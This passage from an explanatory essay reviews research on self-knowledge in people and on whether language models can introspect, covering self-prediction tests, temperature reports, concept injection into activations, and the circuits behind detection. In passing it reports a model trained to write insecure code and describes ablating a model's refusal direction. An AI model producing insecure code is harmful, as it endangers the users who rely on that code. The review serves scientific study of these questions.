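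Other experiments have tested what people base their confidence on. In *Neurocomputational mechanisms of confidence in self and others*, Bang, Moran and colleagues (2022) had people in a scanner bet on perceptual decisions made either by themselves or by one of three other players, who differed in ability. People worked out how confident to be in another player's decision by combining estimates of the player's ability and the decision's difficulty, so they could expect a good player to get a hard decision wrong.

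A person judging her own decision can use cues that an onlooker can't observe. Katyal and Fleming list how clear the picture looked to her and how easily the answer came. They think confidence in a single decision may therefore arise in largely different ways when people judge themselves and when they judge others. But some cues are available to both. If Mara takes a long time to choose, she and Tom can both notice the delay and conclude that she was unsure, possibly by the same process.

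So these experiments give us good reason to doubt symmetry of evidence, at least for confidence in simple decisions. They reveal less about the process, because Mara's mindreading system might interpret the ease with which an answer came as one more clue, as Carruthers holds, or that ease might produce a feeling of confidence without mindreading.

### Stimulating the area of overlap

A scan can show that an area is active during a task but not that the task depends on it. Mattes and Soutschek therefore tried to change activity in the overlap that Vaccaro and Fleming had reported. They passed a weak electric current through the scalps of 35 young adults, targeting the part of the overlap in the upper medial prefrontal cortex. For comparison, in other periods they switched the current off after a few seconds, so that people would feel much the same sensation. If the area contributes to a process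 that serves both abilities, the current should affect both.

In the self-knowledge task, people judged which of two circles held more dots and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. In the mindreading task, they saw a cartoon version of the story about Maxi's chocolate. In the cartoon, Jill watches Jack hold a ball over one of two hats, and while she is away he drops it into that hat or the other one. People then said where the ball was, or where Jill thought it was.

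The current made people less confident in their answers about the dots, but it did not detectably change how well their confidence tracked whether those answers were correct. Average efficiency was 0.53 with the current and 0.44 without it. The current also had no detectable effect on their speed or accuracy in the task about Jill.

This is some evidence that the area affects how confident people feel without being essential to mindreading. Even the evidence for the effect on confidence is fairly weak, since the data were only about two and a half times as likely if the current had an effect as if it had none. Mattes and Soutschek also did not ask people what they felt during stimulation, so they cannot rule out that people noticed the real current and were unsettled by it.

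The lack of an effect on mindreading is hard to interpret because, as Mattes and Soutschek accept, their task may not have been sensitive enough. Adults find it easy to say where Jill thinks the ball is. They should be slowest when her belief is false, but even this effect was too weak to be significant. A task that barely detects the difficulty of thinking about a false belief is unlikely to detect a small change in it. Better mindreaders also tended to be worse at judging their own answers, which is the opposite of what a shared system suggests, but this result was not significant either.

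Brain damage is a much stronger intervention than a weak current. In 2014 Stephen Fleming and colleagues reported that patients with damage to the anterior prefrontal cortex were worse than healthy people at judging their own perceptual decisions. They described the impairment as "domain-specific", meaning it did not extend to every kind of judgement about oneself. If these patients could read other people's minds normally, a defender of a single system for knowing one's own mind and other minds would have to say that the damage had removed only an input to that system.

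## Whether language models report internal states or a self-model

Researchers can see only roughly what a person's brain is doing while she judges her own mind. A language model is a program that continues text, and researchers who have its files can read every number it computes, change a few of them and ask the same question again. They can also ask a different model, or an exact copy of the first. So it should be easier to find out whether a model's self-report rests on inside information than whether a person's does, although nobody has settled whether a language model has a mind to report on.

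### Three sources of a self-report

Google's model Gemini wrote a six-line poem about elephants and then described its creative process. According to the description, it had pictured a family of elephants on the savanna and read the poem aloud several times until the rhythm felt right, but Gemini could not read anything aloud. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), who set the task in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, think Gemini was most likely imitating people's accounts of how they write, since its training text contains many of them.

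A model can also learn facts about itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly describes itself as a "transformer-based language model" because its developers trained it to. The model doesn't need to examine its own design to say this. Nobody has to teach such facts on purpose. In *Tell me about yourself*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) gave models extra training on examples of a behaviour, and the models could then describe it. A model trained on insecure computer code, for instance, can state that the code it writes is insecure. This knowledge makes up a self-model, which a language model can draw on without inspecting what it is currently doing.

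The third source is the model's current internal state. As a model reads, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each word or piece of a word. All its output depends on these numbers in some way, but the question is whether a self-report can also give information about them.

The same true sentence could come from any of the three sources. Suppose a model answers that it isn't sure how long some obscure river is. It may say this because people often write it about obscure rivers, because it has learned that it is bad at geography, or because its activations are different when it has no stored answer and that difference leads to the words "I'm not sure".

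### The outsider test

To separate inside information from the rest, researchers compare a model with an outsider, usually another model, that gets the same input. If the outsider describes the first model as accurately as the first describes itself, the first has shown no inside information. If the first does better, it has privileged access, which in this research means information about its own states that an outsider with the same input lacks. (Nisbett and Wilson asked for the same comparison between people and observers.)

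Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, use a thermometer example to explain why an accurate self-report isn't enough for introspection. An experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature, wakes him and shows him the reading. He correctly reports that he has a fever, and his fever helped to cause the report, but anyone in the room could have read the thermometer. The paper therefore defines introspection in AI as a process that gives information about a system's internal states more reliably than any process a third party could use with no more computation. The definition limits computation because an outsider with enough computing power could examine the model and measure any internal state.

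*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard. The model must be able to use information from its internal states that an observer who sees only the input and output text cannot reliably recover.

On either definition, the result depends on how good the outsider is, because almost any model looks introspective next to a poor one. A good outsider can match even a model that has inside information, if the input also reveals that information. Beating a strong outsider is therefore evidence of privileged access, but failing to beat one is weaker evidence that a model has none.

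### Predicting one's own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Felix Binder and colleagues (2024) applied the test by asking models about their own behaviour in imagined situations, such as whether their answer to a certain prompt would favour a short-term or a long-term option. They trained one model to predict its own answers and a second model to predict the first one's answers, so that both had the same facts to learn from. Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, compared with 31.8% for predictions of Llama's behaviour by GPT-4o, generally the more capable model. The advantage depended on this training and did not extend to more complex tasks.

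Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald (2025) found no such advantage in *Language models fail to introspect about their knowledge of language*. They tested 21 models, without extra training, on grammar and word prediction. Researchers can measure what a model has learned in these areas without asking it anything, because it assigns a probability to every sentence. For example, it might assign a higher probability to "The keys are here" than to "The keys is here". The researchers also asked the models in words which sentence was better. A model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of another model with nearly identical knowledge.

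The two results are compatible. One team trained its models for the task and the other didn't, and the studies used very different outsiders. GPT-4o and Llama come from different companies and differ in many ways, so GPT-4o could easily be wrong about Llama. It is much harder for a model to be more accurate about itself than a nearly identical model is.

### The dispute about temperature

A language model gives every possible next word a probability and picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the choice favours the likelier words. If "grey" is four times as likely as "wise" at a temperature of 1, it is 16 times as likely at 0.5 and twice as likely at 2.

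When Comșa and Shanahan asked a version of Gemini to estimate its temperature, it usually denied having one, so its self-model was wrong. They then told it that it had such a setting and asked whether the setting was high or low. At a temperature of 0.5, it answered "relatively low", saying that its recent responses had been consistent and accurate. At 1.5, it gave a rambling, inaccurate answer. They count the correct answer as a minimal case of introspection because they require only that a report is accurate and that the internal state helped to cause it. Here the temperature affected the report through the text the model had already produced.

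Song and colleagues object that this case is like the thermometer. They had four newer models write a sentence and then judge whether their own temperature setting was high or low. The prompts asked for a factual sentence, a crazy sentence or just a sentence, about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from World of Warcraft). The researchers varied the temperature from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1. Whatever the setting, the models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence.

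A second experiment compared a model's judgment of its own temperature with the judgments of other models that saw the same instruction and sentence. No model did better than chance, and the models were no more accurate about themselves than other models were about them.

The experiments show that these models can't reliably report their temperature, but as Comșa and Shanahan point out, a model has no direct access to that setting. The setting acts on probabilities the network has already computed, and the network gets no sign of it apart from the words that come out. So the failure is weak evidence about whether models can report states that the network itself computes.

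Both sides agree that Gemini judged its temperature by reading its own text. They disagree about whether to call that introspection, which no experiment can settle. Comșa and Shanahan base their definition on accounts in which people know themselves by applying their theory of mind to their own behaviour, a method an outsider can also use. Song and colleagues want the word to mean something an outsider can't do, because a developer gains nothing from a model's self-reports if another program could supply them equally well.

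### Reporting weights that training put there

In *Self-interpretability* (2025), Dillon Plunkett, Adam Morris and colleagues adapted the experiment in which people chose between homes and then rated how much each attribute had mattered. They gave models extra training to make choices using randomly generated weights for the features of the options. The models then reported those weights fairly accurately. Because the weights were random, neither an outsider who saw the question nor a model repeating what people generally care about could have guessed them.

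This is good evidence that models can learn true things about how they choose, but weaker evidence that they look inward when asked. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) note in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that Plunkett's team allowed that the reports might have come from stored self-knowledge rather than from monitoring the decisions as they happened. Similarly, a woman who always buys the largest flat she can afford may know this about herself without noticing her reasons on any particular occasion.

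Morris and Plunkett raised a more general problem in an essay, *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*. A change to a model may cause it to report an internal state accurately even though the state itself did not cause the report. For example, training a model to choose large flats might also make it more likely to write that size matters to it. The training would have produced a true report, but the model's way of choosing flats would have played no part in producing it.

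### Labels made from a model's activations

A model's activations have no everyday names, so asking the model about them directly is awkward. Li Ji-An and colleagues (2025) used labelled examples instead in *Language models are capable of metacognitive monitoring and control of their internal activations*. They gave a model sentences such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried", along with some that described wrongdoing, and recorded the activations each produced. Treating the activations as coordinates, they picked a direction and sorted the sentences into two groups by how far their activations lay along it. They then showed the model sentences with their group labels, and it could often label a new sentence correctly. They concluded that the model was monitoring its own activations.

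Singh and colleagues tried to do the same with simple classifiers that had no access to those activations. The classifiers saw only the numbers that represent each word before the model processes it in context. They matched or beat the model for one way of choosing the direction. Another way was to choose a direction that separates good deeds from bad ones, so a reader could get the labels right from the meaning of the sentences. When Singh and colleagues shuffled the good and bad labels before choosing the direction, so that it no longer followed the meaning, the model did little better than if it had always given the more common label.

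Singh and colleagues also re-examined a study by Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026) of conflicts between what a model has learned and what a prompt tells it. For example, a model may have learned that Paris is the capital of France, while the prompt gives evidence that it is Rome. Steinmetz Yalon's team measured how strongly the activations favoured each answer, divided each measure into three levels, and had the model predict the level. Singh and colleagues trained classifiers that received only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", with no sign of a conflict.

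| What had to be predicted | Model's own accuracy | Accuracy of a classifier that saw two names |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, strength of the true answer | 46% | 50% |
| Llama 3 70B, strength of the false answer | 54% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 27B, strength of the true answer | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 27B, strength of the false answer | 42% | 50% |

The classifiers may have succeeded because some names are much more common than others, and models retain familiar facts more reliably. Whatever the reason, the original results are not evidence of privileged access, but they don't rule it out, because a model might produce the same labels by reading its own activations.

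Shuffled labels are a harsh test of whether a language model reports its internal states, because a direction chosen from them has no particular meaning. Someone who can tell that she is angry could not tell whether an arbitrary collection of her brain cells was active, but we would not conclude from this that she lacks insight into her anger.

Aoki and colleagues asked whether models can control such states. They told a model to repeat one fixed sentence 50 times and to maximise a score it received after each repetition. The score depended on how positive a separate classifier rated the model's activations, but the model wasn't told this. Since the text never changed, the model could raise its score only by changing its activations. Across four models and three sets of sentences, the effects were small and inconsistent. People can sometimes learn to regulate their own brain activity from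 similar feedback.

### Injecting a concept

In the labelling experiments the activations always depended on the text, so an outsider could work from the text. Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, avoided this by changing the activations and leaving the text alone. A model processes text in a series of layers, each of which passes its numbers on to the next. To inject the concept of bread, a researcher goes through these steps:

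1. She gives the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and records the activations at one layer just before it responds.
2. She subtracts the average activations for similar prompts about other words. What remains is a list of numbers, *v*, that represents bread.
3. In a new conversation, she tells the model that she can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so on half the trials.
4. She adds *v*, multiplied by a chosen strength α, to the activations *h* at that layer, so that they become *h* + α*v*. She begins just before the words "Trial 1" and continues while the model responds.
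5. She asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about.

A response counted as a success only if it was coherent, named the right concept, and reported an injected thought before mentioning that concept. The order matters because a model that has just written "bread" for no reason could read its own output and conclude that something was wrong, just as an outsider could.

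Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two most successful models, met all these conditions on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. Lindsey chose that layer and strength after trying many, so 20% is the model's performance at favourable settings. In 100 trials with no injection, the model never reported one, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%.

The models often failed in strange ways. After an injection of "ocean", one model answered that it detected nothing and that the ocean remained calm and undisturbed. Strong injections could make the output incoherent or lead a model to describe a speck of dust as though seeing it. When Lindsey left out the explanation and asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only two of 50 responses suggested that the model had noticed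 the concept.

An injection might make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Lindsey tested this by asking unrelated questions to which the answer was "no", and the injections did not increase the number of "yes" answers. A model might also claim to detect a thought because doing so lets it write about the injected concept, such as bread. So he tried a version in which the model could write about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials.

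Another experiment resembles the one in which people failed to notice that photographs had been swapped. Lindsey put the word "bread" into a model's response where it made no sense, then asked the model whether it had meant to write that. The model usually said the word was an accident. If he had also injected the concept of bread into its earlier activations, it tended to accept the word as intended and give a reason. The written conversation was the same in both cases, so the difference must have come from the earlier activations.

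### Detecting something without knowing what

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the main experiment with 821 concepts and two of the largest openly available models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. The models often reported an injection but named the wrong concept. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 3,542 (75%) were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, but at only 21% of the total.

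Lederman and Mahowald found no relation between models' wrong guesses and the injected concept. If a model could partly read the concept, its mistakes should be near misses, such as "cake" for "bread". Instead, the guesses tended towards common, concrete and pleasant words, whatever the injection was. They conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. On this account, a correct name appears because injecting bread makes a model likelier to write "bread", not because it has recognised the concept. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's view that people invent plausible reasons for what they do.

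Three further experiments separated the ability to detect an injection from the ability to name the injected concept. When the researchers inserted the concept's name into the model's side of the conversation beforehand, the model got much better at naming the concept but only a little better at detecting the injection. When they stopped the injection at the end of the question, Qwen detected it about as often but mentioned the right concept less often, at least for injections into the middle and later layers. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the response, while correct ones came after 15 to 43 words.

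The second result is weaker than it looks, because stopping the injection made no significant difference to how often Qwen mentioned the concept when the injection was in layers 20 to 40. Those include the layers where Lederman and Mahowald found the best evidence that the model was detecting anything. For injections in these layers, continued pressure to write the word can't fully explain the correct answers, although the effects of the original injection may have lingered.

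Their controls raise doubts about detection as well. They told a model about a conversation with a different model and asked whether someone had injected a thought into the other model. The model had no evidence about this, but when the researchers injected a concept into it, it often answered "yes", at many layers as often as it did about itself. Even at one of the better layers, Qwen under a strong injection said in 29% of its coherent responses that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injections into itself more often than it made any of these other claims, and only the difference might reflect genuine detection.

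In an earlier version of their paper, Lederman and Mahowald found that a model reported injections more often when asked about itself than when asked about another model, and they took this gap as evidence of direct access. They then noticed that the question about the other model was also much longer. When they asked the model about itself in an equally long prompt, it reported injections about as rarely as it had for the other model. When they used a short question about the other model, the gap shrank but often remained significant. They are now less confident that models have direct access.

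### Confusing a prompt with an injection

Singh and colleagues question what the model detects. In Lindsey's experiment, the activations were unusual exactly when someone had interfered with them, so a model could succeed by reacting to anything out of the ordinary. They therefore added trials that left the activations alone but included a strange instruction in the prompt, such as "You are obsessed with bread."

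Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reproduced Lindsey's result when the only possible answers were an injection or nothing. But they also reported an injection on many trials with the strange instruction. That alone is not much of a mistake, since the instruction does in a sense plant a thought, and the models had no other way to report it. The better test added a third answer, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama then performed near chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen tended to answer that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also succeeded with two answers but failed with three.

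These models evidently can't tell where a disturbance came from, but Singh and colleagues accept that they may still have information about their own states. Similarly, a person can be aware of a tune in her head without knowing whether she heard it in a shop or it came to her by itself.

Lindsey injected a concept into Claude models while they read an unrelated sentence, then asked them either to name the word they were thinking about or to copy out the sentence. All the models did both better than chance, which is some evidence that they can distinguish an injected concept from the text they are reading. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) extends this to models that process images as well as text. It injects a concept at the positions in the network that represent an image and asks separately what the model was thinking about and what it saw. The model gets full credit only if it reports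 the injection, names the concept as a thought and does not claim to have seen it.

The criticism has also changed how researchers measure success. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) builds on Lindsey's method and compares real injections with sham ones, because an injection can raise the number of "yes" answers even if the model has detected nothing.

### How a model arrives at "yes"

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced what happens inside Gemma 3 27B between the injection and the answer. They found features (patterns of activity that researchers can isolate) in the later layers that push the model towards answering "No". These features, which they call gates, are most active when nobody has injected anything. Many thousands of features in earlier layers respond to an injection and weaken the gates. Each contributes a little evidence,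 and once the gates are weak enough, the model can answer "Yes".

To test this account, they reset the gates during an injection to the levels they have without one, and detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the weakened gates into a trial without an injection, the model falsely reported an injected thought up to 25% of the time. When they made the model begin by stating that it had detected a thought and then name the thought, resetting the gates reduced accuracy much less, from 57.7% to 46.2%. This supports Lederman and Mahowald's view that detecting and naming are largely separate.

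The circuit also counts against the idea that some injections just happen to push a model towards "yes". If they did, injecting the exact opposite should push it towards "no". But for pairs made from the more detectable concepts, both an injection and its opposite led to detection 23% of the time.

The ability seems to come from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Before this training, Gemma reported an injected thought about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. In another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, real detection first appeared when developers trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. The same training can hide the ability, because it teaches models to deny having thoughts. When Macar and colleagues removed a direction in the activations that leads models to refuse requests, Gemma detected many more injections but also raised some false alarms.

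| Model | Reported an injection | Also named the concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Lindsey) | 20% or more | About 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen3 235B (Lederman and Mahowald), by layer | 4% to 54% | 1% to 14% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Lederman and Mahowald), by layer | 4% to 32% | 1% to 13% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B (Macar and colleagues), weaker injection | 11% | 5% | 0% |
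| The same, without the refusal direction | 64% | 24% | 7% |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because the teams used different concepts, strengths and ways of grading, and Lederman and Mahowald left incoherent responses out of their percentages. But the last two rows show that a low score can partly reflect what training has taught a model to answer, not only what information it has.

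Most of the detailed work concerns one model, Gemma 3 27B, in which Macar and colleagues found no single attention head that mattered much. Attention heads are the components that carry information from one word to another. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) examines the attention heads of three smaller models. If particular heads turn out to be important in those models, different networks may produce the same answers in different ways.

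### Why beating an outsider is not enough

Suppose a researcher asks a model whether, if told to name an animal, it would give a name that begins with a vowel. The model may start computing a response to "Name an animal", arrive at "elephant", and answer yes. A different model, asked to predict the first one's answer, would arrive at "dog" and predict wrongly. The first model predicts its own behavior better than the second does, but it does so by answering a question about animals and then one about spelling, neither of which is about the model itself.

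Singh and colleagues report that Binder's team accepted this as a possible explanation of its results, and they therefore require a second condition for introspection in a strong sense. The model must have a second-order representation, a state that is about another of its states, as "my answer was a guess" is about an answer. Everything a language model does depends on its activations, including judging whether a film review is favourable, which nobody thinks is introspection.

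Given the same question, an exact copy of the model would also arrive at "elephant", so it could predict the original's answer as well as the original could. Running itself on the question would give the original no advantage. That may be part of why Song, Hu and Mahowald found no advantage over near-twins. But a copy that has not received an injection can't detect from the text whether the original has. Concept injection therefore tests whether a model has information about its current state, which predicting its own answers does not.

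This still doesn't establish a second-order representation. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations' overall size passes a threshold. The rule would detect alterations better than any outsider who saw only the text, but it would not be thinking about the activations, just as a fuse doesn't think about the current. Gemma's circuit is much more elaborate, combining evidence from many features that differ from concept to concept. But it has the same general structure, since its default "No" gives way when enough evidence builds up.

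Lindsey set a similar condition himself and did not claim to have shown directly that any model meets it. He argues indirectly that the concept of bread leads naturally to the word "bread" but not to the word "yes", so a model that answers "yes" must first have registered in some way that it has an unexpected thought. Singh and colleagues reply that the model need only have registered that something is unusual, which could equally be something about the conversation or about itself. Their reply seems right on the present evidence. It fits even the experiment with the misplaced word, because the model may just have checked whether "bread" suited what came before, and the injection made it suit.

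A better test would check what else the model can do with the information that a thought was injected. If it represents the thought of bread as planted, it should be able to discount that thought when it answers other questions, such as what to cook for dinner. A model that only reacts to something unusual might report an injection but still suggest a meal with bread. Researchers could also look inside the model for a state that guides both the report and the discounting.

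The ways a model might produce a self-report resemble the theories about people. Gopnik thinks adults apply a learned theory to themselves, and a model that consults its self-model does roughly the same. A model that reads its own output comes close to Carruthers's theory that we interpret ourselves. A model that runs itself on the question does something much like the transparency method, in which Mara finds out what she believes by thinking about the scissors. Nichols and Stich's monitoring mechanism has no clear match yet, because it copies what a belief is about, whereas Gemma's gates register a disturbance and other parts of the network identify its content. The analogy has important limits. Unlike children, models learn to describe minds by predicting enormous quantities of other people's sentences, so a model can sound introspective long before it has any information about itself.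 An injected concept is also a push towards a topic rather than a belief or an intention. Mara has no reason to experience such a push, and no theory of self-knowledge was meant to explain one.
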